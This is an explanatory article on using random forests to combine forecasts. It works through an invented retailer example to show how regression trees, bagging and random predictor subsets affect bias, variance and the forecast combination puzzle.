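# Random forests for combining forecasts: how resampling and random predictor subsets reduce variance and smooth the response

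## Combining forecasts with a single regression tree

Forecast combination means merging several forecasts of the same quantity into one. In *Forecast combinations*, a review of the field, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. They credit a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger with making it popular among forecasters. Most methods since then average the forecasts, with or without weights. A random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, instead averages the predictions of many regression trees. Each tree sorts past periods into groups with similar forecasts and predicts the mean outcome of the group that a new period falls into. The forest grows every tree on resampled data and considers only a random subset of the forecasts at each split. Both steps address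 weaknesses of a single tree, so this section starts with the single tree.

### The combination problem

Suppose a forecaster has p component forecasts, f₁ to f_p, of one outcome y. They may come from models, people or both. The forecaster also has a record of the component forecasts and the outcome for each of n past periods. A combiner is a rule g that turns the p forecasts into one, ŷ = g(f₁, …, f_p). The forecaster wants to use the record to choose a g that predicts future outcomes with a small squared error.

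In this invented example, a retailer has two forecasts of quarterly sales growth in percent, A from a statistical model and B from the sales manager.

| Quarter | Forecast A | Forecast B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7 |

Every entry in the two forecast columns must be a forecast made before the quarter's outcome was known. Fitted values don't meet this condition. A model fitted to all eight quarters uses quarter 3's outcome to produce its fitted value for quarter 3, so the model that overfits most will look the most accurate. A combiner trained on these values will then rely on the wrong input. The usual remedy, which Wang and colleagues recommend, is to fit each model on the data available at some date, record its forecast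 for the next period, then move the date forward and repeat.

### Weights, and the puzzle about them

The simple average, ŷ = (f₁ + … + f_p)/p, does not use the record. Its squared errors over the retailer's eight quarters add up to 3.97.

Bates and Granger proposed weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and error covariance σ₁₂, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, give the best weight on the first as

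w = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂),

with the remainder going to the second. Nobody knows the variances, so the forecaster estimates them from past errors. In the table the squared errors sum to 6.84 for A and 5.36 for B, and the products of the two errors sum to 1.84. That puts a weight of 0.41 on A and 0.59 on B. A more general version regresses past outcomes on past forecasts, y = α + Σwᵢfᵢ. As Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, point out, the intercept α keeps the combined forecast unbiased even where a component forecast is biased.

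The estimated weights reduce the total squared error only slightly, from 3.97 to 3.91, on the same eight quarters used to estimate them. On the ninth quarter, a weight of 0.41 could easily do worse than 0.50. Across many data sets, estimated weights often do worse than equal ones. The simple average is hard to beat with estimated weights, although in theory the best weights can never be worse than equal ones. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

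The standard explanation is estimation error. Frazier and colleagues restate an argument by Smith and Wallis for the case where the best weight is exactly one half. Estimating the weight then cannot improve on the simple average, and it raises the mean squared error by roughly the mean squared difference between the two combined forecasts. This increase is small. When the best weight is not one half, estimating it can help, but only if the estimate is accurate enough. Often it isn't. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts work showing that an estimated weight can be further from the true optimum than equal weights are. Similar component forecasts make the problem worse. Weiss and colleagues describe "bouncing betas", regression weights that change a lot when the sample changes slightly, and they regard highly correlated inputs as the norm in this field.

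The tests may explain part of the puzzle. Frazier and colleagues simulated data in which the best weight was 0.25, and a standard test rejected equal weights in favour of estimated ones less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. They propose estimating the component models and the weights in a single step, but this doesn't help when the component forecasts come from a person, such as a sales manager. Wang and colleagues also report a dispute over whether the damaging noise enters through the weights or through the component models. Even so, a plain average has remained hard to beat in practice. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network built to combine two forecasting methods beat their plain average in only about 49–59% of cases, depending on the data set.

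This is a reason to be cautious about using a tree, which requires more estimation than Bates and Granger's method. With two component forecasts, their method estimates one weight, while a tree estimates which forecast to split on, where to split it, and a mean for every leaf.

### Growing a tree by hand

A regression tree is attractive because it can combine forecasts differently in different situations. Fixed weights cannot reflect, for example, that the model is reliable in slumps and the sales manager in booms. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023) uses regression trees for a similar reason, since a linear relation between forecasts and outcome might hold in tranquil periods and fail in unusual ones. The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Wang and colleagues complain that studies favouring nonlinear combiners, mostly neural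 networks, rest on fewer than ten time series, possibly hand-picked.

Growing the tree starts with all eight quarters in one group. Their mean outcome is 4 and their squared deviations from it sum to 36. A split names one forecast and one threshold, and sends each quarter left or right according to whether that forecast is at or below the threshold. The standard search, which scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide sets out for users of that Python library, goes through every input and every midpoint between neighbouring values. It keeps the split that leaves the least squared error. If a split sends n_L of the n quarters left, with mean outcome ȳ_L, and n_R right, with mean ȳ_R, the squared error falls by

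(n_L × n_R / n) × (ȳ_L − ȳ_R)².

So the search favours groups of similar size whose means lie far apart. For the retailer there are fourteen candidates.

| Quarters sent left | Threshold on A | Fall in squared error | Threshold on B | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 16.7 | 2.1 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 26.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | **32.0** | 4.0 | 18.0 |
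| 5 | 4.5 | 19.2 | 4.7 | 26.1 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 10.3 |

Splitting A at 3.5 reduces the squared error the most, from 36 to 4. Quarters 1, 3, 4 and 7 go left, with a mean outcome of 2, and the other four go right, with a mean of 6. A tree that stops after one split, with two leaves, is called a stump.

The same search now runs inside each half, with every leaf required to keep at least two quarters. The left half splits into quarters 1 and 4, with mean 1.5, and quarters 3 and 7, with mean 2.5. The right half splits into quarters 2 and 6, with mean 5.5, and quarters 5 and 8, with mean 6.5. The remaining total squared error is 2. On the left, a threshold of 1.9 on A and a threshold of 2.1 on B produce the same split, and the right half has a similar tie. There is no reason in the data to prefer either rule, though the two would send some future quarters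 to different leaves. This example uses A for both splits.

To combine a new pair of forecasts, say A = 2.5 and B = 4.5, the forecaster follows the splits down the tree. A is below 3.5, so the forecaster goes left. A is then above 1.9, so the prediction is 2.5.

This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step and never revisits it. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) gives two reasons for accepting this. Finding the smallest tree that fits the data best is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient method is known, and searching a few splits ahead takes more computation without doing significantly better. It also proves that splitting a leaf never raises the squared error on the training data, which falls to zero once every quarter has its own leaf. Training error is therefore no guide to when to stop, so forecasters set a minimum leaf size, a maximum depth or a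 minimum fall in error instead. The four-leaf tree's total of 2 looks better than the simple average's 3.97, but adding enough leaves would reduce any tree's total to zero. The stump scores 4.00, slightly worse than the simple average, even though it was fitted to all eight outcomes and the simple average used none of them.

### What one revised figure does

If the accountants restate growth in quarter 3 from 3 percent to 4 percent and nothing else changes, splitting A at 3.5 reduces the squared error by 28.1, and splitting B at 3.0 reduces it by 29.0. The tree therefore splits first on the sales manager's forecast instead of the model's, and the two leaf means become 1.7 and 5.6.

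For the pair A = 2.5 and B = 4.5, the stump's prediction rises from 2.0 to 5.6. With trees grown further under the same two-quarter minimum, the prediction rises less, from 2.5 to 4.5. The estimated weight on A also falls from 0.41 to 0.15, but the weighted forecast moves only from 3.7 to 4.2. The simple average stays at 3.5.

The tree reacts so strongly because each split is all-or-nothing and every later split depends on the ones above it. Component forecasts of the same quantity tend to rise and fall together, so several of them offer nearly the same first split, and a small change in the data can determine which one the tree uses. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) notes that differently shaped trees end up performing equally well on large training samples, but that the variation can be very large on small ones. Twenty years of quarterly forecasts make only eighty rows. *Improving Stability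 in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes the common situation in which data accumulate and the retrained tree changes notably. A forecaster who refits the combiner each quarter is in this situation, even without an accounting revision.

### What the steps cost

A tree's other weakness is that its prediction stays constant within a leaf and jumps at the boundary between leaves. If the retailer's model raises its forecast from 3.4 to 3.6, the four-leaf tree raises its own by three points, from 2.5 to 5.5, while the simple average rises by 0.1. If both forecasts were 10, higher than anything in the record, the tree would still predict 6.5.

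A simple case shows how much the steps cost. Suppose one component forecast f is right on average, so that the expected outcome equals f, and suppose its values spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. A tree with K leaves of equal width 1/K does best to predict the midpoint of each leaf. The gap between f and the midpoint is then spread evenly between −1/(2K) and 1/(2K), and the mean square of such a quantity is its width squared over twelve. The tree's mean squared bias is therefore

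1/(12K²).

With four leaves, the squared bias is 0.0052, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07. With ten leaves, it falls to 0.0008. *Analysis of purely random forests bias* (Arlot and Genuer, 2014) gives the general form for a smooth curve s(x) of expected outcomes. With K leaves, the squared bias is, to a first approximation, 1/(12K²) times the average of the squared slope, s′(x)². The tree's steps therefore add more bias where the curve is steeper and almost none where it is flat.

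The response is steep when combining forecasts, since a useful component forecast rises with the outcome. It is also diagonal. Plotted over A and B, the simple average is a plane that slopes in both directions, but a tree can only cut parallel to the axes, so it has to approximate the slope with a staircase of boxes. Suppose p component forecasts are spread evenly and independently over [0,1], the expected outcome is their simple average, and the tree cuts each of them into m equal parts. The mean squared bias is then 1/(12pm²), and the tree needs mᵖ leaves to achieve it. Matching the ten-leaf figure above takes 50 leaves for two forecasts and about 1,800 for five. Real component forecasts are far from independent. They cluster near the diagonal and leave many of the boxes empty, so the true requirement is lower, but the tree still needs many leaves to approximate a one-line formula.

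### Bias, variance and the errors that remain

These two weaknesses correspond to two terms in a standard decomposition. Fix a set of component forecasts x = (f₁, …, f_p) and imagine growing the tree again and again on fresh training samples. *Understanding Random Forests* proves that the expected squared error at x is

noise(x) + bias²(x) + variance(x).

The bias is the gap between the average prediction over all those trees and the true expected outcome at x. The variance is the spread of the predictions around their average. The noise, or irreducible error, is the spread of the actual outcome around its expected value given x.

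A regression tree has bias from steps that stay the same across samples and variance from splits that move between samples. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) notes that large trees have small bias and high variance. Arlot and Genuer show that the variance of a tree with K leaves and n observations grows roughly in proportion to K/n when the splits are placed at random, independently of the data. For the single forecast on [0,1], with outcomes that scatter around f with standard deviation 0.2 and a record of 80 periods, the squared bias and variance add up to about 1/(12K²) + 0.04K/80. Seven leaves minimize this sum, with a squared bias of 0.0017 and a variance of 0.0035. A tree that uses the data to choose its splits can be expected to have a higher variance. Using f itself as the forecast would have avoided both errors.

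The noise in that example is 0.04, almost eight times the sum of the other two terms, and no method of combining forecasts can reduce it. Averaging many trees grown on resampled data reduces the variance and smooths the steps in the tree's predictions. Both effects change how the component forecasts are used without adding information to them. If a port strike halves sales and no component forecast anticipated it, the simple average, the single tree and a forest of five hundred trees will all miss the drop.

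A single tree can, however, correct a constant error that the forecasts share. If A and B are both always one point too low, the tree corrects them because its leaves contain past outcomes rather than past forecasts. A regression with an intercept also learns this correction from outcomes, but a simple average of the forecasts remains one point too low.

The literature describes trees and forecasters in the same words, which makes them easy to confuse. *Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest* (2023) treats each tree in a forest as a forecasting method and the forest as the simple average of those methods. Conversely, *Combining Forecasts Using Ensemble Learning* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2018) presents averaging forecasters as a kind of bagging, which averages models trained on different samples. This comparison assumes that the forecasters learned from independently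 drawn data. Actual forecasters mostly read the same statistics, and Wang and colleagues name overlapping information as a main reason their errors are so highly correlated.

When a forest combines forecasts, correlation arises at two levels. The component forecasts, which are the inputs, have correlated errors because of how the forecasters work. The trees combine those inputs in different ways, and their predictions are correlated because of how the forest grows them. A forest reduces the correlation between its trees, but growing more trees cannot remove errors that all the component forecasts share. To remove those, the forecaster needs a component forecast built on different information.

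## Bagging: averaging trees grown on resampled data

If the retailer had a thousand independent records of eight quarters each, growing a tree on every record and averaging the predictions would remove almost all of the variance, but it has only one record. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, resamples that record to create substitutes for the others. Breiman (1994) described the method in a technical report, *Bagging Predictors*, seven years before he built random forests on it.

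### The algorithm

1. Draw n past periods at random, with replacement, from the n on record. Each draw takes the whole row, meaning all the component forecasts and the outcome. The result is a bootstrap sample.
2. Grow a regression tree on this sample, with every component forecast available at every split.
3. Repeat the first two steps B times.
4. To combine a new set of forecasts, send it down all B trees and average their predictions.

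Some periods appear several times in a bootstrap sample and others not at all. With eight quarters, a given quarter has a 7/8 chance of not being picked in each draw, so the chance that it is left out of the sample is (7/8)⁸, or 34 percent. With n periods, the chance is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, about 37 percent, as n grows. Drawing periods this way also ignores their order in time, a problem discussed in a later section.

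The next table lists four bootstrap samples of the retailer's record, chosen to show how the trees can differ. Each row gives a stump's prediction for A = 2.5 and B = 4.5, first with the original outcomes and then with growth in quarter 3 restated from 3 to 4 percent. When A and B give equally good splits, the stump splits on A.

| Quarters drawn | Quarters left out | Original record | Restated record |
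|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 5 | 2.20 | 5.00 |
| 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8 | 1, 6 | 1.80 | 5.75 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 8 | 4, 5 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 3, 8 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Average | | 1.98 | 3.73 |

The restatement moved the single stump's prediction from 2.0 to 5.6, but it moves the average of these four stumps only from 2.0 to 3.7. In the first two samples, it pushes the point into the high leaf, as it did for the single stump. The mix of quarters in the third sample keeps the split on A. The fourth sample doesn't contain quarter 3, so the restatement cannot affect its stump. A single tree's prediction jumps all at once, but in a large collection the share of trees whose predictions jump grows gradually with the size of the revision.

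### The variance of an average of trees

Let T₁, …, T_B be the trees' predictions for one fixed set of component forecasts. Over repeated training samples each prediction has variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ and therefore covariance ρσ². The variance of the sum of the predictions adds up B variances and B(B − 1) covariances. Dividing by B² gives the variance of their average:

[Bσ² + B(B − 1)ρσ²] / B² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

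Take σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.6.

| Number of trees B | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 |
| 10 | 2.560 |
| 25 | 2.464 |
| 100 | 2.416 |
| 500 | 2.403 |

Adding trees cannot lower the variance below the first term, 2.4. Going from 100 trees to 500 lowers it by 0.013.

The floor exists because all the trees are grown from the same record. Once the record is fixed, the bootstrap samples are independent draws, so the trees are independent too. *Random Forests*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, uses this to divide a tree's variance into two parts. One part, (1 − ρ)σ², comes from the random resampling of a given record, and more trees average it away. The other part, ρσ², is how much the average of infinitely many trees would vary from one record to another. More trees don't reduce this part, because an odd quarter that distorted the first 500 trees will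 probably be in the 501st bootstrap sample too.

In the chapter, ρ is the correlation between two trees' predictions at the same point, over training samples that the forecaster never sees. The chapter warns that ρ is commonly mistaken for the similarity of the fitted trees within one forest, which a forecaster could measure by comparing their predictions across past quarters.

O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, proves that the variance floor is above zero whenever at least one noisy past outcome can contribute to the prediction. In a simulation that kept the inputs of 400 observations fixed and redrew the outcomes 300 times, the variance levelled off within 1.3 percent of a separate estimate of the floor. O'Connell attributes the floor to trees reusing the same outcomes and making similar splits, which often put the same outcomes in the leaf used for the prediction.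 O'Connell also argues that similar splits alone would keep the covariance positive between trees grown on entirely separate observations. This is hard to accept for the correlation defined here, because if outcomes are independent, two trees that share none of them make independent errors, however similar their splits.

The value 0.6 is only an illustration. In the textbook's simulation, which had 50 unrelated inputs and 100 observations, correlations between trees were typically 0.05 or lower. A correlation of 0.05 would put the floor at 0.2 instead of 2.4. Component forecasts of one quantity resemble each other far more than those inputs did, so trees grown on them plausibly have a higher ρ. The next section describes random splitting, which is a way to lower ρ.

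The number of trees needs little thought. Bühlmann's *Bagging, Boosting and Ensemble Methods* treats it as a matter of simulation accuracy, not a setting to tune. In a classification test in Breiman's 1994 report, the error rate fell from 29.0 percent with a single tree to 21.8 percent with ten bagged trees, 19.5 percent with 25, and 19.4 percent with both 50 and 100.

Averaging does not change the bias. All B predictions have the same expected value, so the bagged combiner is exactly as biased as one tree grown on one bootstrap sample. The textbook chapter notes that this bias is typically somewhat larger than that of a full-grown tree on the whole record, because a bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct periods. Bühlmann notes that, oddly, the bagged prediction equals the original prediction plus the bootstrap estimate of its bias, which statisticians would normally subtract. Bagging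 therefore reduces mean squared error only if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

### Why the combiner has to be unstable

In the formula, σ² is the variance of the forecast from a single tree grown on a bootstrap sample. Without bagging, the forecaster would grow one tree on the full record, and that tree may have a lower variance. A fall in variance from 4 to 2.4 can therefore overstate the gain from bagging.

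The sample mean is the extreme case, where bagging does not reduce variance at all. Suppose the retailer predicts every quarter's growth with the mean of n past outcomes, each with variance v, so that the prediction has variance v/n. The mean of a bootstrap sample has a larger variance, (v/n)(2 − 1/n), because resampling adds noise. The correlation between two bootstrapped means is n/(2n − 1), slightly above one half. The product of this variance and correlation is the variance that remains after averaging many bootstrapped means, and it equals v/n. Resampling almost doubles the variance, and averaging only brings it back to its original level. For trees, the textbook chapter reports that σ² is not much larger than the variance of the original tree while ρ is small, so averaging can reduce the variance below that of the original tree.

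Under bagging, fixed linear weights behave much more like the mean than like a tree. On the original outcomes, the four bootstrap samples above give forecast A estimated weights of 0.65, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.36. Although these differ a good deal, a weighted forecast is linear in its weight, so averaging the four combined forecasts is the same as using the average weight, 0.39. This is close to the weight from the full record, 0.41. For A = 2.5 and B = 4.5, the combined forecast rounds to 3.7 with either weight. The simple average has no estimated weights, so bagging leaves it unchanged.

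Bagging can make linear weights worse when there are many component forecasts and a short record. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996), the journal version of the report, simulates 30 inputs and 60 observations, the same dimensions as a panel of 30 forecasters followed quarterly for fifteen years. A standard procedure added inputs to a linear regression one at a time. Bagging helped when the regression used few of the inputs, unless the true model was so sparse that selection was already nearly perfect. The choice of a few inputs is unstable in the same way as a tree's first split. The advantage shrank as more inputs entered, and past some point the bagged regressions had larger errors than the unbagged ones.

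Grandvalet (2004), in *Bagging Equalizes Influence*, repeated this experiment and explained why bagging fails when the regression uses all 30 inputs. Ordinary least squares and its bagged version are then both unbiased, and both are linear in the outcomes. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, least squares has the smallest variance of all such estimators, so bagging can only raise the variance.

Predicting from the most similar past case is another method that gains nothing from bagging. In Breiman's 1994 tests on six classification data sets, bagging changed none of the error rates. With two classes, a prediction can change only if the nearest case is missing from at least half of the bootstrap samples, and each sample has only a 37 percent chance of omitting it. *Bags of Projected Nearest Neighbours* (2025) explains that overlapping bootstrap samples make ρ, the correlation between these predictions,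 too high for averaging to help.

### Smooth statistics

Buja and Stuetzle, in *Observations on Bagging*, worked out the effect exactly for a class of smooth estimators called U-statistics. These average some function over single observations, over pairs of observations, over triples and so on. The variance of such an estimator generally shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of observations N grows. Bagging changes its variance and squared bias only by terms in 1/N². With standard bootstrap samples, the change in mean squared error is approximately

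(2S_var + 3S_bias) / N²,

where S_var and S_bias are constants that depend on the estimator and the data. S_bias is never negative, so bagging never lowers the squared bias at this order. S_var can have either sign. Bagging therefore helps only when S_var is negative and more than one and a half times as large as S_bias.

Bagging never helps when the estimator is the square of a sample mean. This estimator overestimates the square of the true mean on average, because squaring turns noise of either sign into a positive error. Resampling adds more noise, and Friedman and Hall (2007) show in *On bagging and nonlinear estimation* that bagging multiplies the bias by 2 − 1/N, which nearly doubles it. More generally, they explain that bagging perturbs the estimator with extra noise and averages the results. If the estimator's irregularities oscillate, they partly cancel and the variance drops. If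 they don't oscillate, the variance can increase, and if they are lopsided, bagging adds bias.

Trees are not smooth in this sense, as the retailer's restated quarter showed. Buja and Stuetzle acknowledge that bagging improves trees by more than the second-order terms in their analysis can explain. In their simulations, bagging also lowers bias when the true relation is smooth, because averaging rounds off the trees' steps (discussed in a later section).

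Both papers also found that drawing half of the periods without replacement gives nearly the same result as a bootstrap sample, for both trees and the simpler estimators. Repeated rows add no new information, so a bootstrap sample of n periods carries about as much information as n/2 distinct periods. A forecaster can therefore save computing time by growing each tree on half the periods.

### Breiman's experiments

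Breiman (1996) popularized bagging with experiments on real and simulated data. The regression-tree experiments used five data sets: median house prices in Boston census tracts, daily ozone readings near Los Angeles, and three simulations that Jerome Friedman had devised earlier. Breiman set aside a random tenth of each real data set for testing, and generated 200 training cases and 1,000 test cases for each simulation. He compared a single tree, pruned by cross-validation, with the average of 25 trees grown on bootstrap samples. He repeated the whole procedure 100 times and averaged the squared errors.

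| Data set | Inputs | Error, single tree | Error, bagged trees | Reduction (1996) | Reduction (1994) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 12 | 20.0 | 11.6 | 42% | 39% |
| Ozone | 8 | 23.9 | 18.8 | 21% | 22% |
| Friedman 1 | 10 | 11.4 | 6.1 | 46% | 46% |
| Friedman 2 | 4 | 31,100 | 22,100 | 29% | 30% |
| Friedman 3 | 4 | 0.0403 | 0.0242 | 40% | 38% |

The last column comes from the 1994 report, which used smaller test sets for the real data and pruned the bagged trees differently. Bühlmann's review quotes those older figures (39, 22, 46, 30 and 38 percent) as the results of the 1996 paper, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

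These reductions are proportionally larger when the error excludes noise that no method can remove. In the first Friedman simulation, this noise has a variance of 1, and the error without it falls from 10.4 to 5.1, or by about half.

Breiman compared bagged trees with a single tree, which is a weak benchmark. A forecaster would also need a comparison with a simple average of forecasts, but the experiments couldn't provide one because their inputs were variables such as room counts and temperatures, not forecasts of the outcome. The results are good evidence that a forecaster who wants to use a tree should use many, but they don't show whether to use trees at all.

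### Influence instead of variance

Grandvalet doubts that variance reduction explains bagging. Averaging would reliably reduce variance if each tree were grown on its own independent data set, but bagging resamples a single data set, so the variance may fall or rise. Grandvalet argues that bagging always evens out the influence of individual observations.

One experiment estimates the centre of a distribution from 20 observations. Each observation comes with probability P from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and otherwise from one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1. The sample median gives a weight of one half to each of the two middle observations, and bagging spreads this weight over their neighbours. Grandvalet measured the variance of each estimate over 1,000 repetitions.

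| Proportion P from the wide distribution | Average | Median | Bagged median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| 0.05 | 0.321 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| 0.2 | 1.062 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 0.7 | 3.565 | 1.121 | 1.544 |
| 1 | 5.020 | 6.933 | 6.143 |

Bagging spreads the weights in the same way in every row, which lowers the variance where the neighbours are informative. At P = 0.7, the neighbours are mostly wild values, and bagging raises the variance by 38 percent. Bagging does not affect the average, which already weights all observations equally.

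In a regression the corresponding quantity is leverage, the change in a fitted value when its own outcome changes by one unit. Bagging halved the spread of leverage across observations in the 30-input regression. This helps when the influential observations are outliers that pull the fit in the wrong direction, as most are, but it can hurt when they are the only evidence about an important region. For example, a forecaster's record might contain one quarter of deep recession, when the component forecasts and the outcome all fell to values seen at no other time. On average, 37 percent of the bagged trees are grown without that quarter, which protects the combiner if the quarter was a fluke but harms it if the next recession looks the same.

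The variance formula and Grandvalet's account are compatible. The formula is an identity and holds in all five rows of the table, but it cannot predict whether the bagged estimate will beat the original, because σ² and ρ are inputs to it. Influence gives a reason why the bagged estimate does better in one data set and not in another.

Later work mostly supports Grandvalet, at least on stability. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, consider how many observations can each, when removed, move a prediction by more than some amount ε. They prove that for any method with bounded predictions, bagging with enough repetitions keeps the share of such observations below a constant times

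(1/(nε²)) × p/(1 − p),

where p is the chance that a sample includes a given observation. With bootstrap samples p is 0.63 and the last factor is about 1.7. The bound requires no assumption about the data, not even that observations are independent. It guarantees that no more than a few quarters can each swing the forecast, but the forecast may still be wrong. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, tested a close relative of bagging on assigning causes of death from interviews with relatives. It made unstable classifiers much more stable, in a pattern that fits Grandvalet's account. It made classifiers that were already stable less so, because a finite number of resamples adds random noise that shrinks only slowly as the number grows.

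### Out-of-bag error

The periods that a bootstrap sample leaves out can serve as a test set for the tree grown on that sample. For each past period, the forecaster averages the predictions of only the trees whose samples left it out and compares this average with the outcome. The mean of the squared differences over all periods is the out-of-bag error. Unlike a tree's training error, it doesn't fall to zero when every period has its own leaf.

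Quarter 5 is missing from the first and third of the retailer's four samples with the original outcomes. The stumps grown on those two samples predict 5.67 and 6.25 for it, which average 5.96, and the outcome was 6. Quarter 7 appears in all four samples, so it has no out-of-bag prediction yet. With a hundred trees, a quarter practically never appears in every sample.

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), which introduced the method, cites evidence that the out-of-bag error is as accurate as the error from a test set the same size as the training set. The textbook chapter describes it as almost identical to leave-one-out cross-validation, and it requires no additional fitting. With few trees, it overstates the forest's error because each period's out-of-bag prediction uses only about 37 percent of them. With σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.6, the part of the variance that averaging can remove is 0.064 for 25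 trees, but about 0.174 for the roughly nine trees grown without a given period. With 500 trees, the two figures are 0.003 and 0.009.

Definitions of out-of-bag error differ slightly. Breiman's version averages the predictions of the trees grown without a given observation and then takes the error of that average. The formula in Bühlmann's review averages the separate errors of those trees, so it measures how well single trees predict. For squared error, it can never be smaller than Breiman's. A forecaster who wants to know how well the bagged combiner predicts needs Breiman's version. Even in that version, the trees that predict quarter 5 are grown on data from quarters 6, 7 and 8, which would not be available for a real forecast.

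## Random subsets of forecasters: making the trees less alike

With the original outcomes, all four of the retailer's bagged stumps split on forecast A. Resampling changes the mix of quarters, but a forecaster with clearly the best record still offers the best first split in nearly every bootstrap sample. The trees then sort the quarters in much the same way and average much the same outcomes, so their errors are correlated. A random forest also limits each split to a few component forecasts drawn at random, so many trees cannot use the best forecaster for their first split.

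### Once per tree, or at every split

*The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests* (Ho, 1998) draws a random subset of the inputs once per tree, usually half of them, and grows the whole tree on that subset. Ho's trees all use the full training data, so they differ only in their inputs. Breiman's *Random Forests* grows each tree on a bootstrap sample and draws a new subset of inputs at every split. The size of this subset is called mtry. Ho had already suggested changing the subset within a tree and did so in some experiments.

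Suppose the retailer buys two more forecasts, C from a trade association and D from a bank. On the full record, the best first split on A reduces the squared error by 32.0, as before, compared with 26.1 for B, 19.2 for C and 18.0 for D. If all four forecasts are available, every tree grown on this record splits on A first. If only two, drawn at random, are available for the first split, there are six equally likely pairs. Three contain A, and the tree splits on A in each of them. It splits on B when B is paired with C or D, and on C only when C is paired with D. The table gives the share of trees that split first on each forecast.

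| Component forecast | mtry = 1 | mtry = 2 | mtry = 3 | mtry = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| B | 25% | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| C | 25% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

D never gets the first split when mtry is 2, because every pair that includes D also includes a better forecast. In general, if m of p forecasts are drawn as candidates, the r-th best gets the first split with probability C(p − r, m − 1)/C(p, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With p = 20 and m = 6, the best forecast gets 30 percent of the first splits, the second best 22 percent and the third 16 percent, while the bottom five get none. The ranking varies somewhat between bootstrap samples, so the actual shares are less clear-cut.

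These shares are the same whether the subset is drawn once per tree or at every split, but the two methods differ further down the tree. As *A path in regression Random Forest looking for spatial dependence* (2023) notes, a strong predictor is unavailable at an average of (P − m)/P of the splits, where P is the number of predictors and m the number on offer. For A that is half of the splits when mtry is 2. Ho's method concentrates these splits in the half of the trees that never use A, while Breiman's spreads them over all the trees. With Breiman's method, the chance that A is unavailable at all three splits of a four-leaf tree is (1/2)³, or one in eight, and in a tree with 15 splits it is about one in 33,000. A tree that had to start with C can therefore still use A lower down, which should make single trees more accurate than Ho's but also more alike. Ho's version has a practical advantage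 when a forecaster drops out of the panel, since the trees that never used that forecaster still work.

Ho measured how often two trees in a forest put the same test case in the same class. On a data set of DNA sequences with 180 inputs, trees grown on bootstrap samples agreed 91 percent of the time, while trees grown on random halves of the inputs agreed 75 percent of the time. For images of letters, with 16 inputs, the figures were 82 and 66 percent. The bootstrapped trees were sometimes better individually, but the forests grown on random halves were more accurate. The lower agreement between fitted trees is only indirect evidence that the tree correlation ρ falls.

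The method did poorly when a data set had few inputs and few observations, and a forecaster with four component forecasts and eighty quarters has both problems. Ho's remedy is to add sums, differences or products of pairs of inputs. Breiman similarly tried splits on random linear combinations of a few inputs. This suits component forecasts because a single split on A + B can replace a series of separate splits on A and B.

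### What lower correlation is worth

Lower correlation has a price. A tree that must split on a weaker forecast may have a higher variance, a higher bias or both. In the bagging example, single trees had variance σ² = 4 and correlation ρ = 0.6, so an average of 500 trees had variance 2.40. Suppose random splitting lowers ρ to 0.35 and raises σ² to 4.4. The variance of the average becomes

0.35 × 4.4 + 0.65 × 4.4/500 = 1.55.

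The table compares bagging with two forests that have this variance, assuming that bagging has a squared bias of 1.

| | Bagging | Forest, squared bias up by 0.5 | Forest, squared bias up by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one tree | 4.00 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Tree correlation | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Variance of the average | 2.40 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Squared bias | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Variance plus squared bias | 3.40 | 3.05 | 3.55 |

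The forest is more accurate than bagging if squared bias rises by less than about 0.86, the amount by which the variance falls. It is therefore more accurate if squared bias rises by 0.5, but less accurate if it rises by 1.0. Adding trees won't change the second result, because the forest's variance is already almost as low as more trees can make it.

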